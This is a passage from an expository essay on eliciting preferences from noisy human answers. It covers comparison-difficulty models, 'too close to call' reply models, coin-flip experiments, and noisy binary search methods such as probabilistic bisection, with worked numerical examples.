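He and Natenzon leave the distance unspecified. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a formula for it. For options with several attributes, they total each option's advantages over the other, weighting each advantage by how much the person cares about that attribute. The utility gap is the difference between the two totals, and the distance is their sum. The ease of comparison depends on the gap divided by the distance. This ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every attribute, and close to 0 when large advantages on each side nearly cancel.

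Their formula for payments at different dates works in a similar way. Suppose a person can have m pounds today or a larger sum M later, and a pound at the later date is worth D pounds today. If they take the money today, they are ahead by m until the later date and behind by M − m from then on. The advantage of taking the money today is m(1 − D), and that of waiting is (M − m)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives m − MD, the usual difference in present value.

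In the running example, D is 0.7 for a one-year delay. With exponential discounting at the same rate, D is 0.9 for a delay of about three and a half months. The table compares two questions with the same gap. It also includes a pair of three-attribute comparisons that Shubatt and Yang use as an illustration, with all attributes weighted equally.

| Question | Advantages of the first option | Advantages of the second | Utility gap | Distance | Ratio |
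|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pounds today or 100 in a year | 22.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 40 | 0.13 |
| 95 pounds today or 100 in three and a half months | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 0.36 |
| (10, 7, 9) or (3, 15, 5) | 11 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 0.16 |
| (3, 14, 9) or (3, 15, 5) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

With logistic noise on the gap alone and s = 2.5 pounds, the person would err 12% of the time on both money questions. Shubatt and Yang's formula implies more errors on the first, where the person must weigh a long delay against a large increase in the payment. Additive noise also implausibly predicts that people will often take 70 pounds over 71.25 on the same day. In Shubatt and Yang's formula, the ratio for that choice is 1, so only lapses can cause an error.

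Shubatt and Yang tested the formula by asking people to choose between phone plans for a customer whose data use they knew. The better plan was the cheaper one, and participants could earn more by finding it. When a question appeared twice, people changed their answers about 5% of the time if one plan was better or nearly better in every respect, and more than four times as often if the ratio was lowest. They also made more errors, took longer and felt less certain when the ratio was low. These relationships stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the difference in cost.

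This is good evidence that the gap isn't the only source of error, because the researchers set the gap themselves. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs between things people care about, because the phone plan task is largely arithmetic. Participants might have made no errors if they had calculated each total carefully, but nobody can calculate the value of living near work that way.

For choices between delayed payments and between lotteries, Shubatt and Yang had to estimate people's preferences. As the ratio fell from its highest to its lowest level, inconsistency again rose about fourfold for delayed payments, and from 16% to nearly 30% for lotteries. Their model explained 89% of the variation in choice rates across questions about delayed payments, compared with 79% for hyperbolic discounting with ordinary logit noise. For lotteries, it explained 72%, compared with 59% for a leading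 version of prospect theory. The improvement was much smaller for phone plans, where their model explained 36% and the best alternative explained 34%.

### Differences in taste can look like difficulty

A group's choices can violate strong transitivity even if no comparison is especially hard for anyone. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment with snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. One might conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the same percentages would arise if everyone had a fixed ranking and never made an error:

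| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Si tested this explanation on the snack data and on judgments of how similar images looked. In both cases, differences between people explained the violations better than differences in difficulty did.

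Differences in taste can't explain every pattern of choices. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B and 90% choose B over C. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at most 10% prefer B to A and at most 10% prefer C to B, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. Si shows that it would be impossible for only 60% to choose A over C even if each person's answers were noisy, as long as their errors depended only on their own utility gaps.

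The rectangle results are open to Si's objection if they pool answers from inmates who tend to overestimate tall shapes with answers from others who tend to overestimate wide ones. The phone plan results are much less open to it because Shubatt and Yang measured how often the same person changed their answer, assigned questions at random, and knew the correct choice.

### Consequences for an elicitor

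A model based on the gap alone may still be a good approximation within a single binary search. In the running example, the offers in the last three questions ranged from 68.75 to 71.88 pounds. By Shubatt and Yang's formula, the distance between the options varied only between 42.5 and 41.25, so the noise scale would have been nearly constant.

Using the same noise scale for different kinds of question causes problems. Near the indifference point, the distance is about 42 for a delay of a year and 18 for a delay of three and a half months. If the noise scale is 2.5 pounds for the longer delay, the formula implies only about 1.1 pounds for the shorter one. An elicitor who assumed 2.5 pounds for both would trust the answers about the shorter delay too little.

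The noise scale can also change during a session. *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (Kingsley, 2006) found that it fell significantly as people answered a series of paired questions. Kingsley interprets this as people refining their preferences through practice. He also cites other work in which more complex sets of options raised the noise scale.

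Difficult comparisons may also shift people's valuations. Shubatt and Yang argue that someone who can't tell how an option compares with the sums in a price list will tend to place it near the middle of the list. In one of their experiments, participants usually chose payments such as 8.25 dollars in 30 days over payments such as 27 dollars in 750 days. But when asked what sum today would be as good as each payment, they gave the later payments higher values on average. When asked instead what delay would make 27.50 dollars as good as each payment, they again favored the earlier payments. An elicitor who wants to compare options may therefore do better to ask people to choose between them than to compare their values in money.

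Choice probabilities are harder to estimate without the assumption that only the gap matters. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that all the pairwise choice probabilities among many options can be estimated well under strong transitivity, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of options. Under moderate or weak transitivity alone, no method can estimate them meaningfully. An elicitor who accepts that some comparisons are harder therefore needs a specific formula for the difficulty, and will get poor estimates if the formula is wrong.

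### Models with a third reply

Many elicitors force people to choose even when they see no clear difference. Elicitors can instead offer a third reply, such as "too close to call", "about equal" or "flip a coin for me". Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to include such replies in two main ways, both of which keep the model's scores, p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>u/s</sup>.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold in 1967. The person compares noisy utilities, as in the logistic model, but gives a definite answer only if the noisy gap is larger than τ. With θ = e<sup>τ/s</sup>, the probability of choosing i over j is

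p<sub>i</sub>/(p<sub>i</sub> + θp<sub>j</sub>),

and the probability of a "too close to call" answer is

(θ² − 1)p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>/((p<sub>i</sub> + θp<sub>j</sub>)(θp<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>)).

If the noise disappears and τ stays fixed, the person behaves according to a semiorder with threshold τ.

Roger Davidson proposed the other model in 1970. He gave the third reply its own score, ν√(p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>), which depends on both options. The probability of choosing i is then

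p<sub>i</sub>/(p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub> + ν√(p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>)),

and the probability of the third reply is the same expression with ν√(p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>) on top. The third reply takes answers from both options in proportion, so the odds between the two definite answers remain p<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>j</sub>.

The table shows what the models predict for s = 2.5 pounds. I set θ = 3 and ν = 2 so that in both models the person gives the third reply half the time at an exact tie.

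| Utility gap | Model | Better option | Worse option | Too close to call | Errors among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Rao–Kupper | 35% | 17% | 48% | 32% |
| 1.25 | Davidson | 32% | 19% | 49% | 38% |
| 5 | Rao–Kupper | 71% | 4% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | Davidson | 53% | 7% | 39% | 12% |
| 20 | Rao–Kupper | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | Davidson | 96% | 0.03% | 4% | 0.03% |

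In the Rao–Kupper model, people filter out many of their least reliable answers, so their definite answers are more accurate than forced choices. In Davidson's model, definite answers are exactly as accurate as forced choices.

Roboticists use the Rao–Kupper formula under another name. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies robots that learn what a person wants by asking them to compare possible movements. When Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" reply to these comparisons, they called the threshold the minimum perceivable difference. Their model measures utility in units of the noise scale, so a minimum perceivable difference of δ corresponds to θ = e<sup>δ</sup>.

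### Judging lines with a third reply

Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, added a third reply to their line-length task. They asked 113 people to compare a 240-pixel line with one between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Each person saw each of the 12 pairs ten times. In five trials they had to choose a line, and in the other five they could instead let the computer flip a coin. Participants earned more for longer lines and knew that the two lines always differed in length.

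The table gives the results for half of the pairs.

| Difference in pixels | Correct when forced to choose | Correct among definite answers when a coin flip was available | Share of coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 56.3% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 65.0% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 70.7% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 13.8% |
| 15 | 91.0% | 93.4% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 98.3% | 6.0% |

When the lines differed by one pixel, people who had to choose did no better than chance. If they had all recognised that they were guessing and used the third reply, the coin flip, to report it, they would have chosen it nearly every time. But only one of the 113 chose it in all five trials with that pair, and 55 never chose it. Across all pairs, there were 518 cases in which a person chose the coin flip at least once for a pair, and they chose it all five times in only three of those cases. Luce's fixed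 threshold can't explain this, because a person with such a threshold would give the same reply to the same pair every time.

A definite answer is therefore poor evidence that someone can tell two options apart. However, participants had little reason to use the coin flip, since guessing paid just as well. They also knew that there was a difference and may have hoped to notice it, whereas an experimenter asking about preferences cannot promise that one option is better.

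The definite answers were more accurate than the forced ones for all 12 pairs. Adjusted for the smaller number of definite answers on close pairs, the average improvement is 2.3 percentage points. The Rao–Kupper model predicts about 2 points if we set θ to match the share of coin flips on the closest pair, while Davidson's model predicts none. But Duffy and Smith found some evidence that people who were worse at the task flipped the coin more often. The definite answers therefore came disproportionately from the better judges, which could account for part of the improvement. The share of coin flips at larger differences doesn't clearly favour either model. At 15 pixels it was 9%, while the Rao–Kupper model predicts 6% and Davidson's predicts 12%.

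People also used the third reply for reasons unrelated to the lines. Coin flips were more common among people who were more risk-averse in a separate task and among those who thought the computer's coin favoured other people. Choosing the coin flip also took longer than giving a wrong answer, so people were not simply using it to save time.

### Coin flips between patients

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The first group gave 751 votes to the more popular patients and 149 to the less popular ones. The second group gave them 581 and 74 votes, and chose the coin flip 275 times.

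If the people who chose the coin flip saw the patients as equal, they would have split evenly when forced to choose. Splitting the coin flips evenly gives the more popular patients 77%, well below the 83% they received in the forced group. Leaving the coin flips out gives them 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues reject both ways of counting. To match the forced group, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patients.

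This shows that people who choose a coin flip often lean towards one option. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision isn't limited to options of equal value, which seems right. But these results don't show that people flip coins when the gap is large. In the Rao–Kupper model, people use the third reply only when the noisy gap is small, and if forced to choose, they would still pick the better option more than half the time.

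In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for coin flips. Each participant answered 40 questions about patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. The researchers fitted models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The table shows the results for the 106 participants who chose a coin flip at least once.

| Model | When the person tends to flip a coin | Participants it fitted best |
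|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the patients are close in utility | 29 |
| Large difference | the patients are far apart in utility | 11 |
| Both good | both patients have high utility | 22 |
| Both poor | both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Conflict | neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted 30 of the others best, and simpler models without a specific explanation of indecision fitted the remaining six best. The small-difference model is Davidson's model in different notation, with a noise scale of one half. It did better than the other explanations, but for most participants some other model fitted best. With only 20 answers per person to fit three utility weights and a threshold, many of these individual results could be due to chance.

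The conflict model's failure doesn't rule out that trade-offs cause indecision. The model also assumes that people judge each patient only by the feature on which that patient compares worst, and it could have failed because that assumption is wrong.

McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose a patient, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. The comparison was easy, so participants apparently noticed the difference but didn't think it should decide who got the kidney. An elicitor who fitted a logistic error curve to only the forced answers would conclude that participants cared a great deal about one extra drink a week.

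### Interpreting a "too close to call" answer

A "too close to call" answer, unlike a choice between the two options, can be evidence against indifference points both far above and far below the offer. Suppose the offer is 70 pounds today and the person follows the Rao–Kupper model in the table. They would answer "too close to call" 48% of the time if their indifference point were 71.25 pounds, but only about 0.1% of the time if it were 50 or 90 pounds.

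This inference depends on people using the reply when the gap is small. Someone who finds it hard to compare money today with money next year might say "too close to call" when offered 50 pounds today, although the delayed payment is worth 70 pounds to them. An algorithm that treated the reply as a near tie would look for their indifference point around 50 pounds. In moral questions, people may choose a coin flip because they think it is fair or don't want to be responsible for the decision. People also differ in how readily they use the third reply. Duffy and Smith found that 21 of their 113 participants never used it, so an elicitor who assumed the same threshold for everyone would overestimate how clearly those people could tell the lines apart.

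Treating indifference as a range may work better than looking for a single point. Duffy and Smith cite a study by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people could choose a random mixture of a lottery and a sure sum at each row of a price list. Under expected utility theory, people should mix in at most one row, but more than 70% of participants mixed in two or more. An elicitor could look for the lowest sum a person would definitely accept and the highest they would definitely refuse. The midpoint is a reasonable estimate of the indifference point if the person is equally cautious in both directions.

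Follow-up questions can help identify why someone is undecided. If a person can't choose between 70 pounds today and 100 in a year, the elicitor can raise the immediate amount to 75 and then 80. Someone who was close to indifference should soon accept, while someone who finds the comparison hard may remain unsure over a much wider range. The elicitor can also ask which option the person would take if they had to choose. The kidney results suggest that these forced answers contain useful information, but an elicitor should record them separately from answers people gave without pressure. Duffy and Smith also cite an experiment with real goods by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people chose more consistently when they could defer a decision than when they had to make one.

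## Binary search with noisy answers

With logistic noise of s = 2.5 pounds, the person in the running example answers all six questions of an ordinary binary search correctly only about 19% of the time, and the final range contains 70 only in those cases. Over all possible sequences of answers, the estimate is off by 2.75 pounds on average, compared with 47 pence for someone who never errs. About one search in five is off by more than 5 pounds.

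Asking more questions hardly helps. After six answers the range is only 1.56 pounds wide, so no later answer can move the estimate by more than 78 pence.

### The cost of one wrong answer

Suppose the person answers the first question correctly but wrongly refuses 75 pounds in the second. The range becomes 75 to 100 pounds. If they then answer correctly by accepting every offer, the remaining offers are 87.50, 81.25, 78.13 and 76.56 pounds. There is an 89% chance that they accept all four. Each acceptance lowers the top of the range towards 75, so the final range is 75 to 76.56 pounds and the elicitor records 75.78 pounds.

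The estimate is 5.78 pounds too high. Five of those pounds are the distance between the mistaken offer and the indifference point, and the other 78 pence is half the width of the final range. Any wrong answer at an offer d pounds from the indifference point leaves that point d pounds outside the range, and ordinary binary search never returns to values it has ruled out. The final error is therefore at least d pounds, and only slightly more if the person makes no further mistakes.

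The expected cost of a question is roughly this distance times the probability of a mistake:

d/(1 + e<sup>d/s</sup>).

| Question | Offer today | Distance d | Error probability | Expected cost in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 75 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 68.75 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 71.875 | 1.875 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 70.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

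The expected cost is zero at a tie, where mistakes are as likely as right answers but do no harm. It approaches zero far from the indifference point, because the error probability falls much faster than the distance grows. With x = d/s, the expected cost is proportional to x/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>). Setting the derivative to zero gives e<sup>x</sup>(x − 1) = 1, so the cost peaks at x ≈ 1.28. For s = 2.5 pounds, the expected cost is highest for offers about 3.20 pounds from the indifference point. The person errs on these 22% of the time, so the expected cost is about 70 pence per answer.

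The question closest to the person's indifference point is therefore one of the least harmful in the search, although the person is almost guessing. The expected damage from the second question is four times as large. For someone with an indifference point of 53 pounds, the first question would be at nearly the most harmful distance from that point.

An elicitor with a few spare questions would do best to recheck the answers to offers moderately close to the person's indifference point, but they don't know which those are. A long run of identical answers is a useful clue. After the mistake at 75 pounds, the person took the money four times in a row. If the indifference points of people who refuse 75 pounds were spread evenly between 75 and 100, and nobody made mistakes, only one in 16 would give those four answers. The elicitor could check for a mistake with just one more question, by offering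 75 pounds again.

### Repeating each question

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and act on the majority answer. Asking each of the six questions three times raises the chance of getting all six right from 19% to 27%, but requires 18 answers instead of six. The improvement is small because repetition helps little when the person is nearly indifferent. Taking the majority of three answers cuts the error probability from 12% to 4% at 75 pounds, but only from 47% to 45% at 70.31 pounds.

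An elicitor can do better by repeating the close questions more. The table shows how many answers it takes to make the majority right at least 95% of the time. The last column is for an elicitor who stops once one reply is far enough ahead of the other.

| Offer today | Distance from 70 | Answers needed for a 95% reliable majority | Average number if the elicitor stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
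| 62.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 71.875 | 1.875 | 19 | 10 |
| 68.75 | 1.25 | 43 | 22 |
| 70.3125 | 0.3125 | about 690 | about 350 |

Near a tie, halving the distance to the indifference point roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option the person prefers. The last question takes about nine tenths of all the answers, although a mistake on it would matter very little.

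*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a full proof of the standard result behind the stopping rule in the last column. The elicitor starts with even odds on the two possible right answers. If each reply is wrong with probability p, it multiplies the odds on the answer it gives by (1 − p)/p, and the elicitor stops when the odds reach the level they want. For the offer of 68.75 pounds, p is 0.38 and each reply multiplies the odds by 1.65, so one answer must lead the other by six replies to give odds of at least 19 to 1. This resembles the drift-diffusion model, except that evidence accumulates answer by answer instead of moment by moment.

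An elicitor can't work out the required lead in advance, because it depends on the distance to the indifference point, which is what they are trying to find. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, use a rule that doesn't need this information, called a test of power one. The elicitor stops after m answers if the lead is at least

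√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)),

where γ is twice the error probability they are willing to accept. For a 5% chance of error, this means at least ten unanimous answers, or a split of 69 to 31 after 100. The test always ends eventually unless the offer is exactly at the indifference point, in which case there is at least a 90% chance that it never ends.

A test that doesn't require a known error rate needs many repetitions. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, simulated a similar test with a 2.5% limit on errors. It took 34 repetitions on average when single answers were right 70% of the time, 159 at 60%, 692 at 55% and 4,951 at 52%. It needed this many even though it used numerical measurements, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers.

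All these figures assume that the repeated answers are independent. This is reasonable for a simulation that draws new random numbers each time, but a person may remember their earlier answer. If everyone repeated their first answer, the majority of three answers about 75 pounds would be wrong 12% of the time, as often as a single answer. If half of people did so, the majority would be wrong 8% of the time, double the 4% that independence implies. The elicitor would also see three matching answers from each person who repeated their first, and conclude that the question was easy.

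People don't always repeat an answer they remember. Most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers even when a question was repeated right away. But most of those students said they did so on purpose, and deliberate changes aren't independent errors.

Gu and Xu mention a model in which an algorithm may compare each pair of items only once. This is the closest formal match to a person who remembers every answer. Under that restriction, no algorithm can reliably sort a long list without mistakes, however low the error rate. An elicitor can space out repeated questions or replace them with slightly different offers, such as 68.50 and 69 pounds. This works if people judge each offer afresh, but someone who remembers taking 68.75 pounds may feel bound to take 69.

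### Probabilistic bisection

Ordinary binary search fails because it treats every answer as certain. The Bayesian alternative assigns a probability to every possible indifference point and updates these probabilities after each answer. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, credit the method to Horstein, who published it in 1963. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version of it in 1974. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, report that computer scientists overlooked this analysis for decades, probably because it was available only in Russian until very recently.

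The method is now usually called probabilistic bisection. In its basic form, every answer has the same known probability p of being wrong. The elicitor always offers the median of the current probability distribution, so the indifference point is equally likely to be above or below the offer. Both answers then have a probability of one half, so by Bayes' rule the elicitor multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 2(1 − p) and those on the other side by 2p.

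Suppose the elicitor assumes an error rate of 10%, so the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. At the start, every pound between 0 and 100 has a probability of 1%. The first offer is 50 pounds, and the person correctly waits. Each pound above 50 now has a probability of 1.8% and each pound below 50 has 0.2%, for totals of 90% and 10%. The new median must have 50% below it, so the elicitor needs to add 40% to the 10% below 50. At 1.8% per pound, this takes 22.22 pounds, so the next offer is 72.22 pounds.

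The right answer is to take the offer, but suppose the person waits by mistake. The probability on each pound above 72.22 rises from 1.8% to 3.24%, while it falls to 0.36% on each pound between 50 and 72.22 and to 0.04% on each pound below 50. The total probability above 72.22 is now 90%. The median has 50% above it, so the other 40% lies between 72.22 and the median. At 3.24% per pound, that is 12.35 pounds, so the next offer is 84.57.

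An ordinary binary search would have permanently discarded everything below 72.22. Here the region containing the true value still has a probability of 8%, and the table shows what happens if the person answers the next three questions correctly.

| Question | Offer today | Answer | Probability below 50 | 50 to 72.22 | Above 72.22 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | wait | 10% | 40% | 50% | 72.22 |
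| 2 | 72.22 | wait (wrong) | 2% | 8% | 90% | 84.57 |
| 3 | 84.57 | take it | 4% | 14% | 82% | 77.71 |
| 4 | 77.71 | take it | 6% | 26% | 68% | 73.90 |
| 5 | 73.90 | take it | 12% | 47% | 42% | 68.26 |

After three correct answers, the median is back on the right side of the offer that the person answered incorrectly. The elicitor doesn't have to identify the mistake or ask the same question twice. Avoiding repeated questions also reduces the problem of people remembering their answers.

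The method works well if the error rate is constant and known. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson proved in 2013 that the distance between the median and the true value shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. Jedynak and colleagues showed that choosing each question for the largest expected immediate fall in the distribution's entropy is also the best plan for the search as a whole.

Dereniowski and colleagues give a bound on the number of answers a closely related method needs. To find which of n equally likely positions is the right one with failure probability δ, it needs on average at most

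(log<sub>2</sub> n + log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) + 3)/I(p)

answers, where I(p) = 1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in each answer. An error rate of 10% makes I(p) about 0.53. With 100 one-pound intervals and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 26 answers, compared with seven when nobody makes mistakes. Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound has log<sub>2</sub>((1 − p)/p) in place of the 3, which gives almost the same result here but grows without limit as errors become very rare.

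Some physical searches do have a nearly constant error rate because their target is a sharp boundary, which a person choosing between sums of money doesn't have. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (Rodriguez and Ludkovski, 2018) gives an example from other researchers in which a chemical that barely dissolves has contaminated part of a city's water supply. Samples on either side of the boundary differ sharply, so a test is about as reliable just beside it as far away.

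### When reliability falls towards a coin toss

Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg proposed a more suitable model in 2007. A searcher is given a row of n coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before it. The searcher doesn't know the probabilities but can toss any coin as often as they like. The task is to find where the probability of heads crosses a target such as one half.

In the running example, each whole-pound offer is a coin, and heads means that the person takes the money. The probability of heads is 31% at 68 pounds, 40% at 69, 50% at 70, 60% at 71 and 69% at 72. Coins this similar are hard to tell apart, so Karp and Kleinberg accepted any place where the probability comes within ε of the target, rather than only the exact crossing. They showed that the number of tosses needed grows in proportion to (log n)/ε².

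*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) works out the constant in this formula. For a target of one half, the leading term is (log<sub>2</sub> n)/C, where C is the information in an answer that is right with probability 1/2 + ε. When ε is small, C is about 2ε²/ln 2, so the leading term is about (ln n)/(2ε²).

To apply this to preferences, we need to convert ε into pounds. With logistic noise, an answer to an offer r pounds from the indifference point beats chance by about r/(4s) when r is small compared with s. Setting ε = r/(4s), and dividing 100 pounds into n = 100/r steps, turns the leading term into

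8(s/r)² ln(100/r).

| Resolution r in pounds | Answers without noise | Leading worst-case term, s = 2.5 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | about 50 |
| 1 | 7 | about 230 |
| 0.50 | 8 | about 1,060 |
| 0.10 | 10 | about 34,500 |

Halving r takes only one more answer without noise, but with noise it more than quadruples the number of answers needed. It isn't sensible to ask someone 230 versions of the same question to learn their discount rate slightly more precisely, so a resolution of one pound is probably out of reach for someone whose answers are this noisy.

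Gretta and Price's algorithm uses most of its answers on probabilistic bisection with an assumed accuracy of 1/2 + ε. It keeps a list of every place where it asked a question, rather than returning the final median, because the assumed accuracy may be wrong. A place is good if it counts as a success in Karp and Kleinberg's sense. Answers at any other place are right at least as often as the algorithm assumes, so each one raises the logarithm of the probability at the true crossing by at least C on average. This logarithm starts at about −log<sub>2</sub> n and can never exceed zero. The search therefore can't keep asking in bad places for much more than (log<sub>2</sub> n)/C answers, and some places on its list must be good. The algorithm then takes a spaced sample from the list and tests which of the sampled places are good.

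The leading term leaves out smaller terms that matter in practice. In Gretta and Price's simulations with ε = 0.1, their algorithm needed fewer answers than binary search with repetition only when there were about 1,000 or more positions. At a billion positions, binary search with repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers as their algorithm. With the 100 positions of the running example, repetition is likely to do about as well.

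The two algorithms in Karp and Kleinberg's paper are even less practical, although they also avoid a factor that makes repetition inefficient for very large n. Gretta and Price estimate that the better one would become more efficient than repetition only when n exceeds 2 to the power e<sup>31</sup>, a number with trillions of digits.

### Why 230 answers is a worst case

The proof that no algorithm can do better uses a difficult set of coins. Every coin before the crossing lands heads with probability 1/2 − ε, and every coin after it with probability 1/2 + ε. In the running example, this would describe someone who takes 99 pounds today only 60% of the time, although waiting is worth 70 pounds to them. Each answer would carry very little information, even when the offer was far from their indifference point.

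Someone with logistic noise is much easier to question. They almost never err on an offer of 50 pounds, so a few answers are enough to get close to 70. Only the final narrowing takes many answers. If the elicitor knows s, N answers to offers close to the indifference point give an estimate with a standard error of about 2s/√N. With s = 2.5 pounds, about 96 answers would put the estimate within a pound of the true value 95% of the time. The number of answers needed still grows with (s/r)², but without the logarithmic factor that comes from searching the whole range with weak answers.

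Gretta and Price's own algorithm doesn't exploit easy questions in this way. They suggest future research on a search that needs fewer answers when most coins are clearly biased.

### Overconfidence near the indifference point

Using probabilistic bisection with an average error rate does not avoid these difficulties, because the method goes wrong near the indifference point, where most of its questions fall.

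An elicitor that assumes a 10% error rate multiplies the odds in favor of the indicated side of the offer by 9 after each answer. In the running example, the true odds that an answer is right fall below 9 to 1 whenever the offer is within about 5.50 pounds of 70. At 70.31 pounds they are 1.13 to 1. At that offer, one reply would have to outnumber the other by about 18 to justify the ninefold change that the elicitor makes after a single answer. The elicitor soon assigns most of the probability to a narrow region, which may not contain the true value.

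Assuming a lower accuracy shrinks the problem region but doesn't eliminate it. The probabilistic bisection function in SimDesign, an R package, assumes by default that 60% of answers are correct, according to RDocumentation's *PBA*. For the person in the example, that rate is too high within about a pound of the indifference point and too low everywhere else.

One possible solution is to estimate the accuracy at each offer. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017) ask each question a fixed number of times and use the size of the majority to estimate how often the answers are right. But a majority is never smaller than half, so this estimate is too high near a tie. If someone at their exact indifference point answers a question ten times by tossing a coin, the majority will average 62% of the answers. In about a third of such batches, the split is 7 to 3 or wider. An elicitor who takes a 7 to 3 split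 as evidence of 70% accuracy will multiply the odds by (7/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30, because of chance alone.

Rodriguez and Ludkovski measured the effect in simulations with 20,000 answers per search, repeated 1,000 times. In the simplest of their three test cases, the noise was normally distributed with the same standard deviation everywhere, 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows two of their rules for choosing where to ask, both of which use the majority to estimate accuracy.

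| How the search chose its questions | Answers per question | Average error | Average width of the 95% interval | Intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the current distribution | 250 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Random draw from the current distribution | 500 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 30% |
| The more informative of two random draws | 250 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 14% |
| The more informative of two random draws | 500 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 59% |

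The estimates were accurate, but the intervals around them were far too narrow. In this test case, with batches of 250 or 500, the 95% intervals contained the true value in between 2% and 75% of searches, depending on the combination tried. Larger batches helped because they made the estimates of accuracy less biased. With batches of 50, the search often ended at the wrong value with high confidence. An elicitor who gets only a few dozen answers from each person doesn't have enough for batches of even 50.

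Always asking at the median caused a separate problem. Rodriguez and Ludkovski also ran a search that knew the true accuracy at every point, so it couldn't be overconfident. Its medians were very close to the true value, but its intervals stayed wide, sometimes wider than when it chose questions completely at random. Once the median is near the indifference point, the answer to every further question there is almost a coin toss, so they drew questions at random from the current distribution, which puts some of them further from the median.

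Frazier and colleagues avoid estimating accuracy by running the test of power one at each median until the combined answer has a guaranteed accuracy. They then update the distribution as though the error rate were constant. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of different offers, but offers near the indifference point need more and more repetitions. They prove that the error of a weighted average of the offers shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, where T is the total number of answers, provided that accuracy near the indifference point rises at least in proportion to distance from it. Logistic noise meets this condition.

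The guarantee applies to very long searches. When Rodriguez and Ludkovski tried a version of this approach with 20,000 answers, it used them all on fewer than ten different offers and had much larger errors than their own methods.

Their 2018 paper makes better use of the answers by assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with the offer. Someone who takes 71 pounds 60% of the time will probably take 71.50 pounds slightly more often, so answers at one offer help estimate accuracy at nearby offers. After each batch, the method fits a smooth curve to all the answers so far, and so estimates the person's psychometric function during the search. In three simulated test cases, the errors shrank faster than with separate estimates at each offer, and the intervals contained the true value much more often.

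Preference elicitors usually have too few answers to fit a flexible curve, but they can assume a specific one. With logistic noise, the probability that someone with indifference point c refuses an offer of x is 1/(1 + e<sup>(x − c)/s</sup>). After a refusal, the elicitor multiplies the probability of each candidate c by this refusal probability. A refusal of 70.31 pounds multiplies the odds of 71 against 70 by 1.2, and those of 75 against 70 by 1.8. With a constant error rate of 10%, both factors would be 9. The relative probabilities of candidates close to the offer barely change, so the distribution narrows slowly where the answers are unreliable.

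This update depends on the noise scale. An elicitor who assumes s = 1 pound when it is really 2.5 would expect the person in the example to refuse 75 pounds less than 1% of the time, but they actually refuse it 12% of the time. A single refusal would then lead the elicitor to nearly rule out the true indifference point. To guard against this, the elicitor can treat s as unknown too and update the probabilities of both s and c. It can also add a small lapse rate so that no single answer rules anything out.

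## Learning trade-off weights from answers that fail near ties

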